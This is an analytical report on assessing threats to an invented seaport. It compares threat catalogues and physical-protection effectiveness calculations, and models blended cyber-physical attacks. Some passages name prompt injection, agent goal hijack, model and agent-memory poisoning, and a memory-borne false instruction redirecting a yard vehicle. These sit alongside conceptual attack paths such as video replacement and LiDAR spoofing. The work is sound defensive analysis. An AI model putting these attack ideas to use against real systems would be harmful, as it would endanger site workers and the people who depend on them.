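| List | False GPS signal | Sign read as an instruction | Changed PLC setting | Poisoned model update | Opened casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK Enterprise | – | Unclear | Earlier steps only: Valid Accounts | Supply Chain Compromise | Partial: Hardware Additions |
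| ATT&CK for ICS | Effect only: Manipulation of View | Effect only: Manipulation of Control | Modify Parameter | Supply Chain Compromise | – |
| ATLAS | Partial: Physical Environment Access | LLM Prompt Injection | – | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Manipulate AI Model | – |
| EMB3D | – | – | Default Credentials | Partial: Faulty FW/SW Update Integrity Verification | Latent Hardware Debug Port |
| ESTM | Exploit via Radio Interfaces | – | Modify Parameter | Supply Chain Compromise | Maintenance or Debug Ports |
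| NIST AI 100-2 | – | Indirect prompt injection | – | Poisoning | – |
| OWASP, language models | – | Prompt Injection | – | Data and Model Poisoning | – |
| OWASP, agents | – | Agent Goal Hijack | – | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | – |

Some of these matches are judgement calls. The "unclear" entry is the least settled, because ATT&CK Enterprise's AI techniques are so new and the catalogue is meant for business networks, not cameras in a container yard.

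### Gaps

Only ESTM has a good match for the false GPS signal. MITRE describes the technique as using outside radio sources to influence the part of a machine that handles radio signals. The other catalogues probably lack a good match because of their scope. ATT&CK covers what intruders do in networks, the AI lists cover attacks on models, and a GPS receiver that correctly processes a counterfeit signal involves neither. Lack of evidence can't explain the gap, since Raymaker and colleagues documented widespread spoofing at sea.

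ATLAS addresses physical attacks more directly than the other AI lists. One ATLAS entry, reproduced in the threat-sharing platform MISP, describes obtaining printed patterns, disguises, laser pointers and light bulbs to disrupt models or sensors. The entry covers only acquiring the equipment, so an assessor would have to work out from other entries what a laser does to a LiDAR.

None of the four AI lists includes the changed PLC setting, even though it could make an AI system dangerous. If the port's model predicts transformer failures from past temperatures, starting the fans later would make it underestimate the risk of failure. An assessor who examined the model with ATLAS alone would find nothing wrong.

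The best entry for the opened casing is MITRE's *TID-119*, which covers what an attacker could do once the casing is open. Test ports often give direct access to a machine's memory, and *TID-119* warns that an attacker could use one to change data or control the processor while the device is running. It doesn't help with deciding how strong the casing should be.

### Overlaps

All eight lists have something on the poisoned update, but they describe different parts of it. EMB3D covers the device's check that an update is genuine. That check would stop an outsider's forged update, but not one the manufacturer had signed without knowing the training data was poisoned. ATLAS and NIST cover the poisoning itself. The port needs both kinds of entry, so it needs two safeguards: a signature check and a test of the new model's behaviour.

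Overlap also makes the number of matching entries a misleading way to rank threats, because the count shows only how many organisations have written about each one. Ranking this way would put the poisoned update first and the false GPS signal last.

### Conflicting words

The lists also use the same words for different things.

In NIST's taxonomy, "evasion" means giving a trained model an input that makes it err, while in ATT&CK it traditionally meant hiding from a network's defenders. A man whose patterned T-shirt hides him from the port's cameras is evading in both senses, but an attacker who makes a vehicle misread a speed limit is evading only in NIST's sense.

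"Parameter" is more confusing because AI engineers use it for the numbers inside a model, while ATT&CK's Modify Parameter refers to changing a setting on industrial equipment, such as the temperature for the cooling fans. If a port sent this entry to its AI supplier, the supplier could truthfully reply that nobody had changed the parameters, even if someone had changed an equipment setting.

"Poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but the OWASP agent list also uses it for corrupting an agent's memory while the agent is running. To undo the damage, the port would have to retrain the model if its training data was corrupted, or delete the false memory if the agent's memory was.

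Even catalogues from the same publisher can become inconsistent. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK Enterprise's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The ATLAS release a month later still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic, so a technique filed under it in ATLAS could now belong to either Stealth or Defense Impairment in ATT&CK.

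### Three attempts at unification

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) presents the broadest of the recent AI frameworks. It covers attacks on models, agents and supply chains, as well as 25 categories of harmful content. Covering both is useful because an attacker may use one to achieve the other, for example by using a jailbreak to obtain forbidden instructions. The framework lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed subtechniques.

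Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with others on seven points, but the comparison is a poor guide for a buyer. Their framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added agent techniques three months earlier.

The framework's definition of safety is also a problem for a port. Chang and colleagues define AI safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour that matches human values. They don't mention physical injury, though "reliable" could cover some of its causes. The framework's scope includes sensor data and embedded control systems, but it concerns AI systems, so an ordinary PLC with a default password would be outside it.

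*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) combines security threats with failures that need no attacker. Its nine domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. The drift domain would cover the port's outdated transformer model from the earlier example, which most of the lists in the table would miss.

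Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from 2025 and was able to classify all of them. This is a weak test because almost anything fits a category as broad as "misuse", which accounted for 61% of the incidents. The taxonomy clearly covers only two of the five port events, the sign and the poisoned update, and the update could be classified as either poisoning or supply chain.

Huwyler's categories of loss matter more at the port because none of them covers injury. The taxonomy links each domain to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to legal or reputational damage, so that a company can estimate the financial cost. If a vehicle killed a dock worker, the port would have to record the death as a legal or reputational loss.

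Baek and colleagues' September 2026 taxonomy of threats to agents gives each threat several labels instead of one category. The labels record the part of the system the threat affects, the trust boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. A threat can have more than one label of each kind. Suppose a false sentence in a work order enters the yard agent's memory and sends a vehicle down a closed lane a week later. The single label "prompt injection" would not show that the sentence was in memory for a week, during which staff could have found and deleted it.

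The labels don't record the order of events, however, so they can't replace an attack path. The taxonomy also leaves out attacks on ordinary language models unless they have a consequence specific to agents. Its labels for agent type show only where researchers have run tests, so they don't establish where an attack could work. In the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, most of the evidence came from single agents. For a port that uses one agent per vehicle, a blank entry under "multiple agents" would be a reason to run a test.

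### One universal catalogue or several linked ones?

A universal catalogue would remove the need to translate between lists. Huwyler argues that security engineers, lawyers and board members lack a common vocabulary, so the people who would budget for fixing a technical weakness may never hear about it. A single publisher would also be responsible for covering threats that fall between fields, as the false GPS signal did.

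But the three attempts above unify only AI threats, and even these differ in what they leave out. A universal list would also be very large. The five MITRE lists already have about 700 entries in total, not counting the subtechniques in ATT&CK and ATLAS. At two minutes an entry, checking one component against all of them would take more than 23 hours. The publisher could add a filter for each type of component, but filtering for "embedded devices" would produce a list much like the existing EMB3D.

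Merging the catalogues would also mix different standards of evidence. ATT&CK techniques come from real intrusions, while ESTM techniques may be theoretical, and an assessor deciding what to fix first needs to know which kind each one is. Release schedules differ too. Experts on language models may want monthly changes, which would be a nuisance to a manufacturer certifying a braking controller.

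The AI Incident Database offers contributors several detailed classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only basic facts, such as the title, date and organisation involved. A universal scheme with more categories could easily have even more empty fields.

Linked specialist catalogues are therefore the better choice, and some of the links already exist. ATLAS connects the tactics it shares with ATT&CK to ATT&CK's identifiers, and every EMB3D threat links to a public list of software and hardware weaknesses. ATT&CK, EMB3D and ESTM are all available in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so software can read them together.

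The links need updating when the catalogues change. Besides splitting Defense Evasion, MITRE reorganised five industrial techniques in April 2026, including Modify Firmware and Program Download (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). A 2025 assessment that cites these techniques may now point to the wrong level of detail. The port should record the release number beside each entry and note whether the match is full or partial.

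It should also choose lists by component. The yard vehicles need EMB3D for the controllers, ESTM for the sensors and radio links, and ATLAS for the driving model. The substation needs ATT&CK for ICS. The language model needs ATLAS, with the OWASP lists as a quick check for common risks the assessor may have missed.

Linking the lists can't supply an entry that none of them contains. In one of the five events, somebody walks up to a robot, opens it and connects a laptop, and the lists have almost nothing on the minutes before the laptop is connected. Whether the attack succeeds may depend on how long the casing's lock holds and how soon a guard arrives.

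## How do physical security engineers describe and measure threats?

Physical security engineers judge whether a lock will hold until a guard arrives by comparing how long an intruder needs to complete the attack with how long guards need to reach the intruder. Both times depend on who the intruder is, so the engineers first agree on a description of the adversary, called the design basis threat.

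Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented a version of the calculation that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2001) organised the work into three stages: determining the objectives, designing the system and evaluating it. Many people consider Garcia's book the standard reference, according to ASIS International's *Vulnerability Assessment of Physical Protection Systems* (2006), a review of her next book. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance in the same tradition for nuclear sites, but the calculations apply to any fenced site.

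### The design basis threat

The model table in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) has separate columns for armed and unarmed adversaries. Its rows include their number, funding, tools, tactics, insider support and cyber skills. An invented version for the port might look like this:

| Attribute | The port's design basis threat |
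|---|---|
| Number | Three outsiders, unarmed |
| Aim | Sabotage of the substation |
| Tools | Hand tools and a battery-powered saw |
| Knowledge | The yard's layout and the guards' routine |
| Tactics | Stealth until someone notices them, then force |
| Insider help | One contractor who supplies information but takes no part |
| Cyber skills | Commercial software and AI models, but no tools of their own |

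The IAEA warns against combining the most extreme attributes of several adversaries into one that couldn't exist. It also tells assessors to ignore existing defences when they judge whether an adversary is capable enough to include. If the port left out vehicle attacks because it already has bollards, a later manager could remove the bollards because no listed threat justified them.

Some adversaries are too strong for a site's owner to stop. In the IAEA's scheme, the government sets a threshold and takes the main responsibility for defending against adversaries above it. The port can't fight off a military raid, but its plan should state who the guards should call.

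The IAEA suggests reviewing the description regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event changes the threat. That is probably often enough for hand tools, but the row on cyber skills needs the quarterly review recommended earlier for assumptions about AI.

### Detection, delay and response

A site can follow every rule about fences and locks and still be easy to attack, so the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) distinguishes checklists, which show whether required features are present, from performance tests, which show how well those features work. Performance tests measure three functions.

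Detection begins when a sensor registers something and ends when someone determines what caused the alarm. The probability of detection is therefore the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of correct assessment. Delay is the time that barriers and distance add to the intruders' task. It helps the guards only after detection, because they have no reason to set off before then. Response means that the guards reach the intruders and stop them.

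Response has two measures. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that the guards arrive before the intruders finish. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that guards who have arrived in time stop the intruders, whether by arresting them or by making them run away. Multiplying the two gives the system's effectiveness:

P_E = P_I × P_N

### The port's calculation

Suppose the three saboteurs climb the fence, cross the yard and force the substation door. They then need two minutes inside to cause a blackout. The guards take three minutes to respond to an alarm.

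| Stage | Delay | Chance of detection at the start | Time left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 0.5 | 280 s |
| Yard | 60 s | 0.8 (AI video) | 270 s |
| Door | 90 s | 0.5 | 210 s |
| Target | 120 s | None | 120 s |

An alarm counts only if it leaves the guards enough time to respond. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia National Laboratories training course text, calls this the principle of timely detection. All three alarms in the table meet this requirement because each leaves more than 180 seconds. The door is the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm is still useful. Even a perfect sensor at the target would not raise P_I, because it would leave the guards only 120 seconds.

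The guards fail to arrive in time only if all three sensors miss the saboteurs:

P_I = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.95

If P_N is 0.9, then P_E = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the port would stop about 86% of such attempts. Better sensors alone could not raise this above 90%, because the guards would still lose one encounter in ten.

Slower guards reduce the result in steps, as one alarm after another becomes too late:

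| Response time | Alarms that are early enough | P_I | P_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 s | Fence, yard, door | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 220 s | Fence, yard | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 275 s | Fence | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 300 s | None | 0 | 0 |

The location of a barrier also affects P_I. If the guards took 220 seconds, a stronger cabinet that added 60 seconds at the target would make the door alarm useful again and restore P_I to 0.95. A higher fence that added the same 60 seconds would leave P_I at 0.90, because the saboteurs would already have climbed it when they reached the door.

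### The weakest path

Saboteurs could take a different route from the one the port analysed. Sandia National Laboratories therefore teaches engineers to draw an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as a series of areas, one inside another. A protection layer separates each area from the next and includes every door, wall, gate or window an intruder could use to cross it. Software can then calculate P_I for every route through the diagram.

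The site's overall score is the lowest P_E of any path. If the saboteurs could land at the quay by boat and avoid the fence sensor, P_I would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90 and P_E would be 0.81. This would become the port's score, and improving the fence would not raise it.

### What the figure of 0.855 assumes

Multiplying the three chances of a miss assumes that the sensors fail independently. Fog could blind a camera at the fence and another in the yard on the same night, and one power failure could disable all three sensors. In the worst case, the fence and door sensors would miss every intruder that the video missed, and P_I would be 0.8, although each sensor's average performance was unchanged. Gordon and Wyss (2005) pointed to another connection, the growing reliance of physical security equipment on computer systems, which the next section discusses.

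The calculation also assumes a known path and known tactics. Intruders who move stealthily usually set off fewer alarms but take longer, while those who use force are faster and easier to detect. The door's 90-second delay holds only for the tools in the design basis threat, and a better saw would shorten it.

Treating times as fixed is another simplification. The EASI method lets response and delay times vary around an average. If the port's response time had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, P_I would fall only slightly, to 0.94, because the saboteurs usually trigger an alarm well before they reach the door. With a standard deviation of 90 seconds, P_I would fall to about 0.80. EASI also includes the chance that the message reaches the guards, so a radio that failed one time in twenty would reduce P_I by another 5%.

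P_N is probably the least reliable number. Sandia National Laboratories still teaches the method of multiplying P_I from a path model by P_N from a crude computer model, but calls it "now-discredited". The port's 0.855 is likewise a teaching figure. In practice, analysts work out a detailed attack scenario and test it with simulations and exercises in which one team plays the attackers.

Exercises are expensive, so sites run few of them. If the port's guards won nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for P_N would run from about 0.55 to more than 0.99. With P_I at 0.95, P_E could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 0.95. The port can still use the calculation to find a slow response or a badly placed barrier, but the P_E estimate of 0.855 is too uncertain to put in a contract.

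### When guards stop believing the video

The 0.8 for the yard assumes that a guard believes every genuine alarm. But guards can stop believing alarms when almost all of them are false, as the plant operators described earlier did. If 20 cameras each produced five false alarms a night, from foxes, blowing tarpaulins and the port's own night shift, and real intruders came once every two years, one alarm in about 73,000 would be real.

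If the guard believed half of the genuine video alarms, the yard's detection probability would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the software worked as well as before. P_I would then be 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.85, and P_E would be 0.765.

Distrust of one sensor can also spread to the others. If all the alarms appear on one screen and the guard comes to believe only half of the genuine ones from each sensor, P_I falls to 0.66 and P_E to 0.60. The guard's judgements of successive alarms aren't independent. A guard who has just dismissed a fence alarm as a fox may dismiss the yard alarm for the same reason, though another guard might find two alarms in a row convincing.

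False alarms also delay the response. The 180-second response time includes checking the picture before anyone sets off. A guard who first had to clear a queue of false alarms could easily lose 40 seconds, and the door alarm would then come too late.

The port could raise the software's alarm threshold, but the software would then miss more people. An intruder who completely defeated the video software would reduce P_I to 0.75, the same as if the guard ignored its alarms. AI video may still be better than a simple motion detector, which can't tell a fox from a person.

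A supplier's detection rate is not enough to judge detection by, because it usually covers sensing and leaves out assessment. The IAEA's evaluation methods include testing how alarm-station staff assess alarms. The port could send testers across the yard on ordinary nights without warning the control room, and count how often a guard sets off in time. Counting how often the software draws a box around the tester would measure only sensing.

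### From effectiveness to risk

P_E is the chance of stopping an attack that happens. To compare the substation with other places that need money, an assessor also has to consider how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, combined the three:

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

Here P_A is the probability of an attack, 1 − P_E is the chance that it succeeds, and C is the consequence. If the port expects a 10% chance of an attack each year and a blackout would cost $4 million, the risk is 0.1 × 0.145 × $4 million = $58,000 a year.

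Suppose better training for the guards costs $15,000 a year and raises P_N from 0.9 to 0.98. P_E rises to 0.931 and the risk falls by $30,400 to $27,600, so the training looks worthwhile. But if the chance of an attack is really 1% a year, the training saves only $3,040, which is less than it costs, so the decision depends on P_A, the number the port knows least about.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of attack?

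Good data on rare attacks hardly exist. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, a critique of the formula used in the water sector, says that statistically valid data and intelligence on malicious threats are lacking or arrive too late.

More data wouldn't fix the formula's deeper problem, which is that it treats P_A as a separate input even though P_A depends on P_E and C. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, contrasts the formula with its equivalent in safety engineering. Reinforcing the port's substation door doesn't change how often lightning strikes the substation, but it may lead saboteurs to choose another target. Wyss, who works at Sandia, cites a 1976 warning by Norman Rasmussen, a pioneer of nuclear risk assessment, that security risks can't be quantified this way because attacks aren't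 random.

Suppose the vehicle charging station is a second possible target, with a P_E of 0.7 and a loss of $1.5 million. Saboteurs who want to cause the greatest expected loss will choose the substation, where it is $580,000 per attempt, compared with $450,000 at the charging station. After the port's training, the substation's figure falls to $276,000, so they switch to the charging station.

The port's risk is now 0.1 × $450,000 = $45,000 a year. The training has saved $13,000, which is less than its $15,000 cost and less than the $30,400 calculated with a fixed P_A. Fixing P_A can also underestimate the saving, since the training would save the full $58,000 if the saboteurs gave up altogether.

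*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised a similar formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox favoured models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. The charging station example is a small model of this kind. It works only because it assumes the saboteurs know the port's P_E and want to maximise damage. Wyss doubts that game theory can handle many adversaries and targets, especially for rare attacks with extreme consequences.

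Wyss would instead rank attacks by difficulty and consequence, and deal first with those that are easy and very damaging. Difficulty includes the number of people an attack needs, their training and tools, any insider help and the personal risk they would run. The port can then make an attack harder, reduce the damage it would do or make it impossible. Wyss would use P_A only for short-term decisions, such as whether to add patrols after the police warn of a planned break-in.

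Difficulty is a better basis for the port's long-term spending, because its managers can change how hard an attack is but can only guess how many people want to try. Judging difficulty still takes expert opinion, though, and experts may rank the same attacks differently. Wyss also argued that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood. That is still plausible for climbing a fence or cutting through a door, but much less so for an attack that begins with a default password, because in the 2026 tests AI models did in minutes what used to take specialists days.

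## How can cyber and physical threats be assessed together?

The port's guards have an estimated 85.5% chance of stopping saboteurs at the substation, but only if the video, the alarms and the guards' route all work normally. An attacker could interfere with any of these through a computer. A network specialist who found a flaw in the video server would probably report a risk to data or service, without knowing that if the guards lose more than 30 seconds, the door alarm will come too late. *A New Approach for the Cyber/Physical Security Evaluation of Operational Systems* (Kerschner, Glantz and Goranson) warns of this gap at nuclear facilities, where automating a building can create weaknesses if specialists from different fields don't fully understand how its systems depend on each other.

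### Four words with two meanings

The two professions share a vocabulary but use it differently.

| Word | Usual meaning in network security | Usual meaning in site security |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something that could go wrong, such as tampering with a message | The adversary, as the design basis threat describes them |
| Vulnerability | A specific flaw, such as a default password | A weakness in the site's protection as a whole |
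| Detection | Software flags suspicious activity | A sensor registers an intruder and someone confirms the cause |
| Response | Staff or software block an account or disconnect a machine | Guards reach the intruders and stop them |

*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, 2022) uses "vulnerability assessment" to mean the calculation of P_E, which does not involve searching for software flaws. In the framework by Hatami and colleagues, "response" ranges from alerting an operator to disconnecting an AI agent from machinery, but does not include sending a guard.

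How site security defines "detection" also affects what guards do. *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling* (Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) simulates a reactor site where guards go to investigate when a fence sensor raises an alarm, but go straight to defensive positions when a camera confirms an attack.

Confusing the two meanings can make a calculation wrong. Suppose the port's network team reports a response time of 30 seconds because its software blocks a suspicious account within that time. A site planner who used this figure for the guards would conclude that they had three minutes to spare after the door alarm, when they have only 30 seconds to spare. A detection figure is just as easy to misread. An alert that software logs at 2 a.m. and somebody reads at 8 a.m. may count as a detection in the network team's statistics, but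 it wouldn't have helped the guards.

Some sources define "blended attack" narrowly. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) definition covers cyber attacks that support a physical attack, but not physical attacks that support a cyber attack, such as an intruder opening a patrol robot's casing to take over its software. The port needs the wider meaning, which covers any attack path with both cyber and physical steps.

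### A common record

The two teams don't need identical vocabulary if they describe each event with the same fields. The record below combines ideas from the methods in earlier sections. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether it helps teams find more threats. The table applies it to two invented events at the port.

| Field | Cyber event: false video | Physical event: blocked road |
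|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Saboteurs with a contractor's stolen login | The same saboteurs |
| Access | Remote connection to the video server | Public land with a view of the yard |
| Technique | Replacing live video with earlier footage | LiDAR spoofing |
| Boundary crossed | From the contractor's network to the security network | From the air outside the fence into a vehicle's LiDAR |
| False belief or command | The guard believes that the yard is empty | The vehicle's software registers a wall and orders a stop |
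| Physical effect | The chance of detection in the yard falls from 0.8 to 0 | Stopped vehicles block the guards' road and add 60 seconds to their response |
| Consequence | A blackout is more likely | A blackout is more likely |
| Evidence | Testers took over cameras in a 2023 exercise that Maccarone and colleagues describe; untested at the port | Researchers have stopped a car with a phantom wall; the 60 seconds is a guess |

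The "physical effect" field matters most because it turns one team's finding into a number the other can use. "Video server compromised" would mean little to the head of the guards, but "detection in the yard falls to 0" can go directly into the calculation of P_E. For a vehicle or a transformer, engineers can express the effect in seconds, metres or degrees.

The "false belief or command" field shows where an independent check could interrupt the attack. For example, a guard could discover that the video was false by looking out of a window, whatever the attacker had done to the server. The assessor should write "none" for an event that deceives nobody, such as a thief copying the container schedule.

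Evidence that a technique works needs to be recorded separately from evidence of its effect. LiDAR spoofing works in published tests, but nobody has measured how much a row of stopped vehicles would delay the port's guards.

Records can also form a chain. If one record describes an intruder opening the robot's casing, the physical effect might be that a laptop is connected to the robot's test port. That connection becomes the "access" entry in the next record, which might describe false commands sent to the robot.

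### What the port's separate assessments miss

With the road blocked, the guards take 240 seconds instead of 180. The door alarm leaves them only 210 seconds, so it no longer helps. The false video removes the yard alarm.

| Attack | Useful alarms | P_I | P_E | Chance that protection fails | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fence, yard, door | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.145 | – |
| False video | Fence, door | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
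| Blocked road | Fence, yard | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Both | Fence | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.405 |

The chance of failure rises by 0.405, which makes the saboteurs more likely than not to succeed. A manager who added the two separate increases would expect a rise of only 0.225.

The difference arises because the video and the door alarm back each other up. Normally, the door alarm matters only if the fence sensor and the video have both missed the saboteurs, which happens in 10% of attacks. It catches half of those, so losing it causes a drop of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. When the video is false, the door alarm is the only backup for the fence sensor, which misses half of all attacks. Losing it then causes a drop of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, five times as large.

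Teams that assess these threats separately miss this because each assumes the other's equipment is working. The network team studies the video server and assumes the guards will respond in their usual time, while the yard's engineers study the vehicles and assume the guards will see any intruder on the screen. An increase of 0.045 would probably put the blocked road near the bottom of the engineers' list.

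The joint calculation can also show where a physical change would offset a computer problem. The stronger substation cabinet considered earlier would add 60 seconds of delay at the target, making the door alarm useful again. P_E under both attacks would rise from 0.45 to 0.675, even if nobody fixed the video server or the LiDAR.

Another remedy is to add a different kind of sensor. ITEA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), which covers AI security systems for sites including seaports, recommends millimetre-wave radar when cameras are unavailable or degraded. If a radar on a separate network detected 60% of intruders in the yard, P_E under both attacks would be (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.72. This assumes the guards act on a radar alarm even though the false video shows an empty yard.

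### Blended attacks on model nuclear sites

Most published measurements of blended attacks come from hypothetical nuclear sites, because the defences of real sites are secret. Tavares and colleagues modelled a research reactor with 36 possible routes for an intruder. In their model, a cyber attack that replaced the video around the reactor reduced the probability that the security system would stop an intruder on the weakest route (P_E) from 0.90 to 0.54.

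That result depends heavily on the team's assumption that false video would cut the double fence's chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.02, even though the fence also had infrared sensors. This would be realistic if guards ignored every infrared alarm that the false video didn't confirm, but some guards would go and look. The team also kept the response time fixed at 150 seconds, so the study couldn't show what happens when an attacker slows the guards as well.

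The closest parallel to the port calculation is the simulation by Maccarone and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. Six attackers tried to reach a small reactor defended by 12 armed guards. The team disabled every possible combination of four detection systems and simulated 600 attacks on each. These are five of the 16 combinations:

| Systems disabled | Attacks that the defenders defeated |
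|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Cameras | 97.7% |
| Fence sensors | 97.2% |
| Cameras and fence sensors | 65.2% |
| Cameras, fence sensors and door sensors | 16.8% |

Losing only the cameras or only the fence sensors barely changed the defenders' failure rate, but losing both raised it by 32.6 percentage points. The team therefore recommends putting the two systems in separate network zones, so that one intrusion can't disable both.

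Disabling only the door sensors raised the defenders' success rate to 99.5%. The team suggests that guards had been rushing towards door alarms and exposing themselves to gunfire. A sensor's value therefore depends on what the guards do when it goes off, which an assessor can't learn from the equipment alone.

In the simulation, the guards' radios always worked and the guards never suspected a cyber attack. Real guards who learned of such an attack might become more alert, or hesitate because they no longer trusted their alarms. Maccarone and colleagues warn that the numbers apply only to their hypothetical site.

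Exercises with human players show how much the result depends on the site. *Cyber-Physical Attack* (Hahn, 2026) describes how specialists attacked three reactor designs on paper, assuming that a cyber attack had weakened the cameras, the door locks, the perimeter sensors or some combination of them. At the first, the defenders lost only when at least two of the three systems had failed, and they still won with one of the three possible pairs. At the second, they won against every combination because the attackers needed about 5,000 seconds to finish their task. At the third, the attackers could win by using a vehicle to lure guards outside. Depending on the guards' rules of engagement, the attackers could win without a cyber attack.

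*Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which the defenders won all four scenarios. Cyber attacks delayed detection considerably but left the guard towers, lighting and physical barriers working. The defenders lost six guards in the last scenario, which used an adversary stronger than the design basis threat. The team also concluded that a tired, understaffed or disorganised guard force could have lost some of the scenarios.

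Cyber attacks therefore seem to matter most at sites where the guards have little time to spare. The port has a 30-second margin at its most important door, so it is probably more like Hahn's first design than the second.

### Graphs that lead from a network to a machine

The calculation of P_E starts after someone has already disabled the video. An attack graph can show how they got that far. It describes each step by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. Suppose s is the set of facts currently true at the port. A step is possible if s contains all its preconditions, and it produces the new set

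s′ = (s − facts the step makes false) ∪ facts the step makes true.

For example, LiDAR spoofing requires a clear view of a vehicle on the guards' road. It makes "the road is clear" false and "a vehicle is blocking the road" true. Software can then search for any sequence of steps that ends in a loss.

Early graphs of this type didn't treat physical and digital steps equally. In *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the targets are physical but every entry point is digital, so the graph can't represent an attack that starts with opening a robot's casing. *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (2023) defines the critical path as the feasible path that takes the least effort. This is useful for predicting what an opportunist would do, but saboteurs may accept more effort to do more damage.

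Some graphs also use evidence that arrives during an attack. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) describes one, Bayes-CAPS, that uses alerts to update the probability that an attacker has compromised part of a power system. Suppose the port's staff think there is a 2% chance that somebody has tampered with its video server. An alert then arrives of a type that occurs in 80% of cases with tampering and 5% of cases without it. The probability rises to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, which would justify sending a guard to walk the yard. The network team's alert would then help the site team to detect the saboteurs.

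Most of these graphs stop when a machine fails, but staff then respond to the failure, and an attacker may be waiting to exploit their response. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) joins three diagrams to study this danger. An attack graph covers the intrusion, a fault tree shows how equipment failures combine, and an event tree follows the safety measures that staff take afterwards. These may include putting a controller into maintenance mode or connecting diagnostic equipment, either of which can expose a device that an attacker couldn't reach before.

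The team tested the method on a simulated chemical plant. With only the attack graph and the fault tree, their software found no route to the critical failure. When they added the event tree, it found a route in which the attacker uses a safety response to launch a second cyber attack. The team then confirmed every step on a test bench. Their model covers only known software flaws and assumes that staff follow the written procedure, so it wouldn't include an opening that a technician creates by improvising.

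The port could have a similar weakness. Suppose a phantom wall stops a vehicle on the rail crossing, and the recovery procedure tells staff to switch on the manufacturer's remote connection so that a technician can move it. A network assessor would find the connection switched off and consider it safe, while a safety assessor would approve the procedure because it clears the crossing quickly. But an attacker with the technician's password could cause the stop, wait for staff to switch on the connection, and log in.

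### Starting from the worst consequence

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method that starts from the harm an attack could do. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) summarises its four phases. The team chooses the events that would do the most harm, maps the systems behind them, works out what an attacker would need to know and do, and then changes the engineering so that a cyber attack can't produce the physical effect. If the team can't do that, it looks for ways to detect the attacker's preparations.

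In the first phase, the team assumes that the attacker already has access, passwords, expert knowledge and equipment. This avoids arguments about how likely a break-in is. It also leaves out the effect of fences, firewalls and guards, so the first phase complements the calculation of P_E, which measures what such defences achieve.

The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and weights the scores. In the laboratory's example, the score is

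3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost.

"Breadth" is how widely the attacked technology is deployed, and "integrity" is how confident the owner is that a repaired system can be trusted. The guide applies the formula to a real accident at a power plant, where a loss of power disabled the control system. The pumps that lubricated a steam turbine didn't start, and the damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The event scored 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54%.

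These weights would be a poor choice for the port. An accident that killed several workers but did no other damage would score 2 × 5 = 10 points, or 14%. A five-day power cut that hurt nobody would score 15 points, or 21%, for its duration alone. Freeman and colleagues invite owners to change the weights, but raising safety to the maximum of 3 would only make the two scores equal. The port should study every event that could kill someone, whatever its total score.

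CCE also discards events that nobody could cause by cyber means. The port should keep them, because the easiest way to cause a blackout may be a physical attack with a simple tool such as a saw.

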